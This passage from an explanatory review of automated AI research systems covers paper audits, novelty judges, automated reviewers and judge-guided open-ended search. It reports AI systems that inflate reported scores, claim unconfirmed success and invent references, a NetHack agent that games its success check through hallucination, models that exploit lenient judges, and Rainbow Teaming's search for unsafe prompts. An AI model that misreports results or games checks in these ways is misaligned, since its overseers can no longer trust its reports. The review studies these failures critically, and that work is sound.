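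*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026. Each system wrote 15 papers across five practical computing problems, such as sending data cheaply between cloud providers. Each problem had a fixed program that scored solutions. The team re-ran the submitted code and compared the result with the score in the paper, leaving out one problem whose scores depend on the hardware. They also looked up every reference and had language models judge whether the method in the paper matched the code. A separate automated reviewer rated clarity and soundness from 1 to 4.

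| System | Reported score confirmed (of 12) | Invented references | Method matches code (of 15) | Clarity | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, later version | 5 | 0 of 159 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 | 3 of 196 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| DeepScientist | 11 | 42 of 201 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 | 21 of 222 | 12 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| ScientistOne | 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

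All five systems produced writing that was better than their research. The clarity and soundness ratings come from a model, but the re-run scores are an outside check and support the same conclusion. In four of the AI Scientist's seven failures, the writing model had taken the most favourable number from a different experiment. One of its papers reported a score of 25.39 for code that scored 22.79.

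The team designed ScientistOne, their own system, around the properties that the audit tests, so its lead is no surprise. The comparison also puts the AI Scientist at a disadvantage, because the team had to rewrite many of its instructions to make it work on these tasks. They advise against comparing its figure for matching code with the others. But ScientistOne shows that a system can avoid many of these faults. While drafting, it links each factual claim to a log entry, a score or a reference, and a program checks that the source exists and that the main score is right. Further checks, some of them by language models, cover the finished text. One paper still passed even though it described an evolutionary search guided by a language model and its code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one.

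The programs were often better than the papers about them. When the team scored the best of each system's three attempts, ScientistOne beat the human baseline on all five tasks, and the AI Scientist beat it on four. Someone who just needs a cheap way to send data can check the program's score and ignore the paper, but anyone who wants to know why the program works has to rely on the paper's description of the method, which for most of these systems was often wrong.

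None of these audits inspected the code and logs of human papers in the same way, so they show that automated papers often fail, but not how much more often than human ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies involving language models. None of the studies whose code ran could be fully reproduced. The survey also cites a test in which a research agent reported success on all eight of its tasks, but a check confirmed none of them.

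These results will soon be out of date, because the newest models named in the audits are from early 2026. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed developments up to June 2026, found that fully automated systems had not yet consistently met the standards of major conferences.

Conferences already have many papers to check, and Liu and colleagues cite 19,525 valid submissions to ICLR in 2026. They use a mathematical model of authors and reviewers to show how papers that are easy to produce could add to the problem. In their model, a growing workload gives reviewers more reason to judge by appearances, which gives authors more reason to write papers that merely look sound. The model describes a possible cycle and does not forecast what will happen at any particular conference.

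### Ideas before and after the work

The audits mostly find fault with how the systems carry out and report research, so the systems' ideas might still be good. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested the quality of a model's ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They had 49 researchers in natural language processing each write a research idea and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate others on the same topics. Then 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel (5.64 out of ten, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas) and slightly less feasible.

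In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from the model and some from humans. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on an idea and wrote a short paper, which other researchers again reviewed blind. Ratings for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. This closed the earlier gap, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

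People did all the experiments in the follow-up, so a coding agent's mistakes cannot explain the drop. The novelty ratings fell too, although the underlying ideas were the same. Reviewers who see only a proposal have to imagine the details and the results, and they may rate an unfamiliar combination of methods generously. The model was from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the result counts against using even experts' ratings of untested ideas to decide which are discoveries.

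In other systems, too, few ideas survive testing. Miyai and colleagues cite a report by DeepScientist's makers that about 5,000 generated ideas led to only 21 real scientific innovations. A low yield is acceptable in an open-ended search if there is a reliable way to separate the 21 from the rest.

### Hypotheses tested in a laboratory

The strongest positive cases come from biology, where people tested the systems' hypotheses on living cells. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0. A scientist writes a research goal, and the agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses.

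In one project, the system searched for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Several of its suggestions inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory at doses that doctors could use in patients. In another, it proposed new drug targets for liver fibrosis (scarring), and drugs aimed at them reduced the signs of scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. In the third, it proposed an explanation for how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. A team of biologists had already confirmed that explanation in experiments but had not yet published it.

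These are outside checks, but they support fairly limited claims. Many drugs that act on cancer cells in a dish later fail in patients. In the bacterial case, the biologists had already found a question that could be answered, and finding one is often a large part of research.

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, did more of the work between experiments. Luo and colleagues describe a loop in which Robin generates hypotheses, people test them in the laboratory, and Robin uses the results to refine its next proposals. The goal was a treatment for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away waste, and suggested drugs that might do this. After a first round of tests, it suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which increased the cells' uptake of waste. Robin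 then proposed an experiment on gene activity to find out why, and analysed the data, which pointed to a gene involved in moving fats out of cells.

Robin's tests were also on cells, so they support studying ripasudil further but do not show that it preserves sight. They are still better evidence than most of the audited papers provide, because the people at the bench knew which experiments had taken place and Robin could not replace an inconvenient result with a dataset of its own. People had also chosen the disease, so everyone knew beforehand why a positive result would matter.

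## How well do models judge novelty and quality?

Laboratory tests are too slow and expensive to run on every idea that a system such as Robin can generate, so most automated scientists use a language model to choose among the ideas. The model judges novelty before the experiments begin, and often judges quality once a paper is written. Its judgments are most likely to be right when nobody has tuned the ideas or papers to score well with it.

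### Catching copies and keeping new ideas

A novelty check can fail by passing an already published idea or by rejecting a new one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* To create copies of published ideas, they chose 95 papers that appeared after the judge's training data ended and had a model rewrite each one as a new research proposal in four ways. The mildest rewriting only changes "we did" to "we propose". The most thorough one starts from a different problem and omits the original names and specific numbers, but keeps the central contribution. Each check compared the 380 proposals with pools of up to 20 papers that included the original. The team then removed the originals, which made the same proposals new relative to their pools, and ran the checks again.

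To get new ideas, the team had a model generate 3,000 proposals from recent papers. They kept 400 proposals for which another model found at least one of the proposal's contributions in papers published later and none in the most similar earlier papers. Researchers had therefore considered at least part of each idea worth pursuing.

| Check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Same proposals rejected, original removed | New ideas rejected |
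|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's study | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, 2024 version | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, later version | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

The filter in the first row caught every copy, but only because it rejected nearly everything. AutoResearchClaw, which compares keywords, never flagged a new idea as a copy, but it missed every copy that was more than lightly reworded. ScholarEval has no pass mark of its own, so the team had to set one. The best possible mark would have caught 359 copies but also rejected 29.5% of the new ideas. CoI-Agent largely avoids this trade-off, probably because it rejects an idea only if an earlier paper is almost identical.

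If a model mistakes a copy of an existing idea for a new one, the search wastes an experiment and may produce a paper that presents an old result as new. Rejecting a new idea can harm an open-ended search more, because the idea never enters the archive and later ideas can't build on it.

### Checking claim by claim

Most good papers combine something new with something old, so Liu and colleagues built a check, ClaimNov, that looks at each contribution separately. A model extracts up to four claims from a proposal and labels each as a problem, method, resource or result. The program finds the most similar claims of the same kind in earlier papers, and a model rates from 1 to 5 how fully each one covers the new claim. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and sorted from highest to lowest as $e_1, e_2, \dots$, and the claim's coverage is

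$$a=\frac{\sum_i 0.5^{\,i-1}e_i}{\sum_i 0.5^{\,i-1}}.$$

If the three closest earlier claims are rated 4, 2 and 2, the ratings become 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. The coverage is then (0.75 + 0.125 + 0.0625)/1.75, or 0.54, so the claim's novelty is 0.46. The proposal's score is a weighted average of its claims' novelty. A stronger model then reads the claims, their matches and the ratings, and makes the final decision on whether any one paper already tackles the same core problem in the same way.

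ClaimNov caught 367 of the 380 copies, or 97%, and rejected 1.5% of the new ideas. When the same final judge read the eight most similar abstracts instead of the list of claims, it caught 373 copies but rejected 11.8% of the new ideas. A fixed rule based on the ratings, with no final judge, did almost as well as ClaimNov, catching 349 copies and rejecting 1.8% of the new ideas. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from splitting the proposal into claims.

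The team also tested proposals that were only partly new. They rewrote 160 conference submissions for which a reviewer had said that an earlier paper already contained one of the contributions. The conference had accepted 62 of these submissions. ClaimNov rejected 3% of the accepted ones, while the 2024 AI Scientist's check rejected 53%. The team then made 100 hybrids by adding a published contribution to a new idea. ClaimNov passed 91, CoI-Agent 76 and the 2024 AI Scientist 18. ClaimNov was worse than ordinary text matching at identifying the source of the old contribution. It ranked the right paper first for 21% of the disputed submissions and 25% of the hybrids, compared with 37% and 74% for the better of two text-matching methods.

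The 97% figure comes from a closed pool in which the original was always one of about 20 papers. An automated scientist first has to find the original in the whole literature. When the team enlarged the pools to about 200 papers, ClaimNov caught 28 out of 40 of the most thorough disguises, down from 35.

A bigger problem is that language models more often reinvent a published idea than disguise one. A model had matched 407 of the generated proposals to earlier papers with the same idea. ClaimNov rejected only 18% of these, compared with 55% for the judge that read abstracts. Those matches were unreliable, so human annotators checked a small sample of the generated ideas. They decided that 17 of 45 supposedly new ideas had been done before, and ClaimNov had rejected none of the 17. Its rate of false alarms is therefore low partly because it rarely rejects anything but a close copy.

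### The wording of the question

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how much judgments of novelty depend on how the question is asked. From a 2026 conference, they chose highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed. They paired each paper with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced in one attempt, and asked six models which was more novel. They assumed that the human idea was always the right answer. A computer science professor who compared 30 pairs without knowing the sources chose the human idea every time, although the strongest model had got 25 of those pairs wrong.

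One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a leading conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another simply asked which idea was novel. Leaving out the reviewers cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Contradictory verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, whether or not the assumption about the human ideas holds. Every judge was more accurate on these pairs with the prompt that mentioned reviewers than with the team's standard prompt. Other changes helped some judges and harmed others, so a prompt that works well with one model may fail with another.

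Giving the judge related papers improved the judgments of only some models, and sometimes made judgments worse. In one case, a model had rated a combination of two concepts as novel, as reviewers did. After reading a paper on each concept, it called the idea a direct combination of existing ingredients. The AI Scientist's novelty check, which searches the literature repeatedly, scored lower than the cheapest plain prompt.

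People often use model judges to show that one idea generator beats another. Sternlicht and colleagues compared stronger and weaker generators from the same model family and found that changing the judge's prompt alone reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. A reported gain in novelty is therefore weak evidence unless it holds under reasonable changes to the prompt.

### What experts prefer

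Experts sometimes reach the opposite conclusion from models. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions, which are easier to judge than full proposals because they involve no method or results. They used a model to reconstruct the questions behind published computer science papers, then gave other models the background papers and asked each for five new questions. Two experts and two model judges compared 50 of the reconstructed questions with the best of GPT-5.5's five and chose the less obvious one, without being told which was which.

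| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts found many of the model's questions narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked a model judge about this, it also rated the generated questions as more tied to their sources, though it hadn't counted this against their novelty. With only two experts and 50 comparisons, the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference in preferences.

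*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, drawing on 6,749 scientists. Models proposed hypotheses for the problems in recent preprints, and the preprints' authors rated them for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Three model judges, all from 2025, also rated the hypotheses, and none of their ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any of these measures. These judges scored most hypotheses slightly above the middle of the scale. Schopf and Färber (2026) found a similar pattern in *Is this Idea Novel?*, where judges mostly gave scores of 3 or 4 out of 5 and looked for some novelty even where there was none.

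Training on expert ratings helped. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' scores, and in biology it agreed with a scientist about which of two hypotheses was more novel 69% of the time. For comparison, reviewers of the same conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, though that is a different task. A model trained this way also learns the raters' biases. The scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated them as less novel, and they cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than whether it was new. An archive chosen by their preferences might therefore leave out unusual stepping stones.

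### What the field did next

Comparing ideas with later research tests them without relying on anyone's taste. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a model propose 200 ideas, half of them after reading papers published before June 2023, and compared them with 27,589 papers from the next 30 months. An idea's score depended on the citations and venue of the best similar paper, and was zero if there was none. Among the ideas based on earlier papers, those that a model judge rated as more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). The judge gave the two halves almost the same overall rating, although the half based on earlier papers scored 2.5 times as high.

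This suggests that the judge's ratings are a poor guide to what researchers will take up. It doesn't show that the judge was wrong about novelty, because the score rewards resemblance to published work, and a very unusual idea may have no close match within 30 months. Jiang acknowledges this bias. The study also used only one judge. Its design is flawed too, because the training data of the model that wrote the ideas ran to December 2023 and may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate.

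### Interesting mathematics

Models come closer to people when they rate mathematical problems. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate school contest problems and variations on them for interest and difficulty. Across 12 models, each model's average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in the average human ratings. When the researchers split the people into two groups, one group's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models matched people about as well as people matched each other.

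However, the models mostly failed to reproduce the range of human opinion about a problem, which averages don't show. Their ratings of interest were also much more closely tied to difficulty than people's were. In people, one rating accounted for 47% of the variation in the other on average, compared with 90% or more in reasoning models. A search that relied on such a model might favour problems just because they are hard. These results come from only 18 problems. The researchers also surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about past Olympiad problems, but neither group consisted of research mathematicians. Gangloff's test on Mathlib theorems, in which a model did about as well as a simple formula, is closer to research.

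### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Expert ratings are expensive, so researchers sometimes check instead whether several models agree. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had three models score 75 papers from five automated scientists. Gemini's and Claude's scores correlated at 0.907, which the paper treats as validation of automated evaluation. GPT-5.4's scores correlated at only about 0.32 with either. No person rated the papers, so the study can't show which model was right.

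The 0.907 correlation is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because it mostly reflects a single distinction between two groups of papers. Fifteen of the papers came from FARS, a commercial system, and 60 came from four other systems. Claude gave all 60 the lowest possible score, and Gemini did so for all but one. Both gave nearly all the FARS papers a higher score. Among the 15 FARS papers, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only about 0.17. The judges agreed that FARS was better than the other systems, but they hardly agreed on which of its papers were best, and a search relies on that judgment to choose what to build on.

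Even real agreement between judges can come from a shared mistake. Language models are trained on similar text and may share a bias toward certain phrases. In Sinhahajari and colleagues' comparison, the two model judges gave the same verdict 52% of the time, but each matched an expert only 22 to 40% of the time. Adding a third model with the same biases would have made the panel look more reliable without bringing its verdicts closer to the experts'. The experts' own 60% agreement doesn't prove them right either, but they at least know the field from outside the text.

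### The automated reviewer's mistakes

Yamada and colleagues had a better test for the AI Scientist's automated reviewer. They compared its verdicts with real conference decisions. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 0.66, the same as for human reviewers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of bad papers that it rejects, where "good" means only that the conference accepted the paper.

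The automated reviewer and the human reviewers had the same average error rate across good and bad papers, but they tended to make opposite mistakes. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the bad papers and rejected 17% of the good ones, while human reviewers accepted 17% of the bad papers and rejected 52% of the good ones. Which kind of mistake matters more depends on how many good papers there are. If 10 out of 100 papers deserve acceptance, these rates imply that the automated reviewer would accept about 47 bad papers and 8 good ones, and human reviewers would accept about 15 bad papers and 5 good ones.

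| | Automated reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers accepted (of 10) | 10 × 0.83 = 8.3 | 10 × 0.48 = 4.8 |
| Bad papers accepted (of 90) | 90 × 0.52 = 46.8 | 90 × 0.17 = 15.3 |
| Share of accepted papers that are good | 15% | 24% |

The automated reviewer accepts about 8 good papers and 47 bad ones, while the human rates give about 5 and 15. About 44% of the papers in the test were good, and with that mixture 56% of the automated reviewer's acceptances would be good. The same reviewer looks much less reliable when it reviews papers from a system that produces many weak ones.

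The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same when the share of good papers changes, that they apply to papers written by AI, and that the conference's decisions were correct. Very bad papers may be easier to reject than the ones in the test, while polished papers with invented results may be harder. The automated reviewer's error rate for bad papers has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the 47 could be between about 38 and 56. The human figures come from a different conference, NeurIPS 2021, where two committees reviewed the same papers independently. These figures measure how often one committee disagreed with the other, and Yamada and colleagues say that the comparison isn't exact.

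Under these assumptions, the automated reviewer would make a poor final judge but could be a useful first filter. It would cut 100 papers to about 55 and keep eight of the ten good ones. A human committee would cut them to 20 but lose half of the good ones. Someone would still have to check the automated reviewer's remaining 55 papers against their code and results.

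## What happens in long runs with a model as judge?

The automated reviewer's error rates come from papers that nobody had tuned to get its approval. A long open-ended run keeps what its judge accepts and builds on it, so the run can drift towards work that the judge wrongly accepts, and a mistake that is rare at the start can become common. The run can also stop producing anything new, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

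### False labels in ACES

In ACES, the puzzle generator whose archive filled with mislabelled puzzles, the false labels spread because of how the program chose its examples. According to *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023), the program starts each new puzzle by picking a combination of skills at random. It then takes one puzzle from each of the three nearest occupied cells of the archive and shows these to the writing model. The program always uses the same puzzle when it draws on a cell that holds only one, but it uses each puzzle in a cell of 100 once in 100 draws on average.

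The mislabelled puzzles were in cells for rare combinations of skills. Those cells held few other puzzles, so the program kept choosing the mislabelled ones as examples, and misleading descriptions spread through later generations.

Accounts of the remedy differ slightly. Dharna and colleagues report that the team hid the false comments from the labelling model. In the original paper, the labelling model still reads a description, but one that a model writes separately, without reference to the requested skills. Either way, the remedy keeps the request from influencing the label. Pourcel and colleagues say only that it mitigates the problem, and they warn that any search guided by a model's feedback is open to the same kind of exploitation.

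The difficulty score in ACES was harder to fake. Another model tries each puzzle 50 times and a Python interpreter checks its answers, so a puzzle that the model solves only once scores 98 out of 100. Pourcel and colleagues point out that a puzzle could get this score without being hard if it accepted answers at random one time in 50, but they never saw this happen.

### A classifier and its replacement

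Rainbow Teaming looks for a language model's weaknesses by using a MAP-Elites archive to collect varied prompts that make the model respond unsafely. In the initial version, a classifier estimated how likely each response was to be unsafe, and the search optimized for higher estimates. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the system, told Dharna and colleagues that the search found prompts so unlike ordinary text that the classifier began to mark safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not produce unsafe responses.

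The team replaced the classifier with a language model that compares a new response with the one already in the cell and picks the more harmful. Samvelyan says this judge proved more resistant. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) compares the two evaluators and shows another advantage. The classifier's estimate cannot exceed 1, and the search soon reached that limit, after which the archive rarely changed. With the language model as judge, the archive kept changing even after it was full of successful prompts. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) repeats the comparison and calls the search with this judge more open-ended.

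But continued changes are weak evidence of continued improvement, because a judge that has to choose between two responses can always pick one. The search could keep replacing entries indefinitely without improving the archive. *Rainbow Teaming* does report that the version with the classifier found worse prompts, but this was a qualitative impression.

### A loophole in the game

In both of those systems, a model misjudged the output, but in *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) the flaw was in an ordinary program. *Motif* trained agents to play NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon and fights monsters. The game displays short messages such as "The door opens." *Motif* showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model, asked which it preferred, and trained a small network to turn the preferences into a reward. The reward for a message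 fell each time the message recurred in the same game, so an agent could not keep earning the full reward by opening the same door.

An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. This result is good evidence for using a model's judgement to find stepping stones, because the game's own program calculated the score.

The hardest task was finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. With the model's reward added to the task's own, the agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts according to the original paper, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. But it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, killed it, and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations. Other monsters then looked like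 random characters, and the agent avoided attacking them. When one next to it looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success.

Agents trained on the task's reward alone never found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the model's reward gave the agent the skills it needed to exploit the flaw. When they counted only successes without hallucination, the agent succeeded less often but still did well. Rewording the prompt to Llama 2 produced an agent that went down the dungeon as intended.

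The success test was an outside check because no model's opinion affected its result, but it tested what the agent saw rather than where the agent was. It seemed adequate while agents were too weak to find this loophole. A fixed check may therefore need to be inspected again whenever the search becomes more capable.

### Novelty formulas and noise

A search can also go wrong when a formula judges novelty instead of a model. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this in a simulated maze with nine rooms and a reward only in the last. An agent trained on that reward alone never found it. Agents also rewarded for encountering things they predicted badly usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents still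 learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs.

Novelty search could have the same weakness. If a robot's motors were so noisy that the robot stopped somewhere different each time it ran the same network, the program could count each stopping place as a new behaviour, even though the network had learned nothing.

As late as 2025, Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still called reliable exploration around noise an open problem. Earlier remedies tried to separate what an agent could learn from what was simply random, but they needed strong assumptions or a great deal of data. Hou and colleagues instead reward learning progress. Their agent predicts what it will see next, and another network estimates how large the prediction error would have been before the latest update. The reward is

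$$r = \mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_{\text{before}}\right]-\varepsilon_{\text{now}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the mean squared error. Suppose that, for a view through a new door, the expected earlier value is 2.0 and the current value is 1.2. The reward is 0.8. For a random television channel, both values stay near 2.0 on average, so the agent earns about nothing. In noisy mazes, this agent explored more places than agents using other formulas.

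Noise is easier to guard against than a judge's mistakes. A designer can work out in advance why random channels attract a curious agent and write a formula that ignores them, though that formula would still reward the agent for trivial changes such as rearranging silverware. Nobody knew in advance which strange prompts would fool Rainbow Teaming's classifier, and the search found them only because they raised the score.

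### Which flaws training finds, and how fast

Two studies from 2026 measured how models learn to exploit a judge when its verdict is their only reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems. Some judges accept empty answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, the team multiplied how often the model produced each kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepted it. For example, if the model writes 256 answers per training step, 1% are a lone brace, and the judge accepts 60% of those, the brace earns about 1.5 rewards per step. If another 4% just assert that the answer is correct and the judge accepts 30% of those, they earn about 3.1. The model should therefore exploit these assertions first, even though the judge rejects them more often.

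Exploitation became established in 12 of the main experiment's 36 runs. The product correctly identified the first flaw that the model exploited in all 12, and the judge's error rate alone did so in six. By the time exploitation was established, each of these flaws had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where an accepted empty answer was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward. However, the researchers had to plant empty answers in earlier training because the model almost never produced them on its own. Control runs without planted answers had no exploitation.

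An archive can make a flaw more common even without further training, because a model that sees accepted finds as examples may produce more like them. This apparently happened in ACES.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used judges that had to decide, without a reference answer, whether a solution to a school mathematics problem looked correct. The table shows the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters over 150 training steps, measured on problems outside the training set.

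| Size of judge (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Across 12 combinations of model and judge, the judges began to fail after an average of about 13 to 49 steps, or roughly 800 to 3,200 answers. By then, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted had risen 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%. Many of these answers were fluent solutions with an error. One added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it.

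In a control experiment, Wang rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct. This raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 5.4 percentage points, whereas no judge had produced a clear gain. It made no clear difference to the smaller model in the table, so the judges cannot be the only reason that model failed to improve. All the models were small, and the study doesn't show how quickly a much stronger judge would fail. Within each family of judges, the larger ones were fooled less, but all were fooled to some extent.

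Errors in the surrounding software can be as damaging as errors by the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that kept rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced all the scoring rules with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose with no ratings, and the software replaced each missing rating with a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the useless instructions as the best.

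Wahi now lets simple mechanical checks overrule the model judge, but never the reverse. The test sets also include cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score is a warning sign. These checks can catch missing ratings or stolen answers, but they can't measure whether an idea is interesting, so the model still has to judge that.

### Models that answer each other

A run can also stagnate without exploiting anything. The simplest experiments feed a model its own output, or let two models answer each other, with no archive and no score. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected versions of Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each conversation began with one sentence from, for example, a novel or a news article, and the models then took 25 turns each without further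 prompting. Of the 50 conversations, 35 fell into repetition. In one, the text went from railway stations at night to coffee shops and then to a list of sentences that all began "I like to go to the local".

Once a loop began, it usually lasted until the end. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) suggests that loops become harder to escape as the repeated text builds up, because the model assigns a higher probability to more repetition. At the start of a loop, its probabilities for the next word look fairly normal.

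Repetition can be harder to notice when the wording keeps changing. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studied 15 long, open-ended simulations in which several models interacted. The models kept using new words, but the range of meaning quickly narrowed, and separate runs ended up much alike. On a measure of variety, the models scored 0.313 lower than people discussing the same topics on Reddit. The models' score fell by only 0.020 between the early and late phases of a run, which suggests that most of the gap was already there in the early phase.

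Models can also settle into a style. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last responses had a recognisable style that differed from other models' and persisted across topics. When different models debated each other, Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano mostly adapted to them. Ko and Geiping also cite a finding by Anthropic that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to little more than symbols.

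### Getting a loop to move

The instruction strongly affects whether the output settles. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025), a model that repeatedly paraphrased its own output settled around one meaning, but the same model never settled when it repeatedly negated its output. Negation kept changing the text, but this kind of change is not discovery.

New material from outside can also help. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted other text partway through. A run counted as moved if its output left its original group of similar texts and was still outside it at the end. When the model could see only the latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens (about 300 words) moved about 36% of runs. When it could see the whole history, 400 tokens moved about half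 the runs and 1,500 tokens moved 75 to 80%. Varied text worked better than the same passage repeated.

These figures should be compared with a baseline of about 35%, which is how often two runs from the same prompt ended in different groups with no insertion. A change of topic after an insertion therefore doesn't prove that the insertion caused it. Kaplanski's results also imply that a system that forgets old material may soon lose the benefit of anything new it receives.

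### Does an archive prevent this?

In these conversations, each output depends heavily on the ones just before it, and nothing filters out repeats. A search with an archive can return to an earlier result and branch from there, and a novelty filter can discard copies. Together, the archive and the filter should prevent the simplest loops, in which the same sentence repeats until the run ends.

A novelty filter and an archive of earlier finds may not stop the ideas from becoming more alike in meaning. A filter that compares wording will admit an old idea in new words, as AutoResearchClaw's keyword check did with rewritten copies of published ideas. Returning to an earlier find helps less if the model develops it in the same direction every time. If the filter is strict and the model produces no new ideas, the archive will stop growing.

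Research agents that run real experiments are a closer comparison, and they also get stuck. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) followed eight independent agents on one research task. The agents settled on five different approaches and mostly refined those. On the study's tasks, extra computing power did not close the gaps between good and bad runs. In tests on 13 tasks, the paper's remedy outperformed both a single run and the best of several runs that used the same amount of computing. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports similar plateaus in one agent over weeks of work and hundreds of experiments. The agent stayed close to its recent successes and became more cautious after bold ideas failed, which would make it likely to abandon stepping stones that score badly at first.

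These agents can raise their scores without inventing much. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 of the best solutions by research agents and, after a manual review, counted only three (1.2%) as new approaches. Even those three used familiar components in an unexpected way. The tasks rewarded performance, not novelty, so the figure doesn't show what the same models would produce in a search that kept unusual solutions.

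Other runs were still making progress when they stopped. The counts of progress in OMNI-EPIC and Enhanced POET were still rising, and Rainbow Teaming's comparing judge was still updating a full archive. These results show that stagnation is not inevitable within the length of a typical experiment, but the progress might not have continued. The original POET's count eventually levelled off, and it too would have appeared to be still rising if the run had been stopped earlier.

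A rising curve can also hide a judge's mistakes, as the filling archive did in ACES. Pourcel and colleagues therefore also measured variety with several embedding models that were not used in the search. These models represent texts as lists of numbers, so that a program can calculate how far apart the texts are. Puzzles that differ only in their false labels would count as varied by label, but their embeddings would be close together.

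## Is a search without a fixed goal easier to control?

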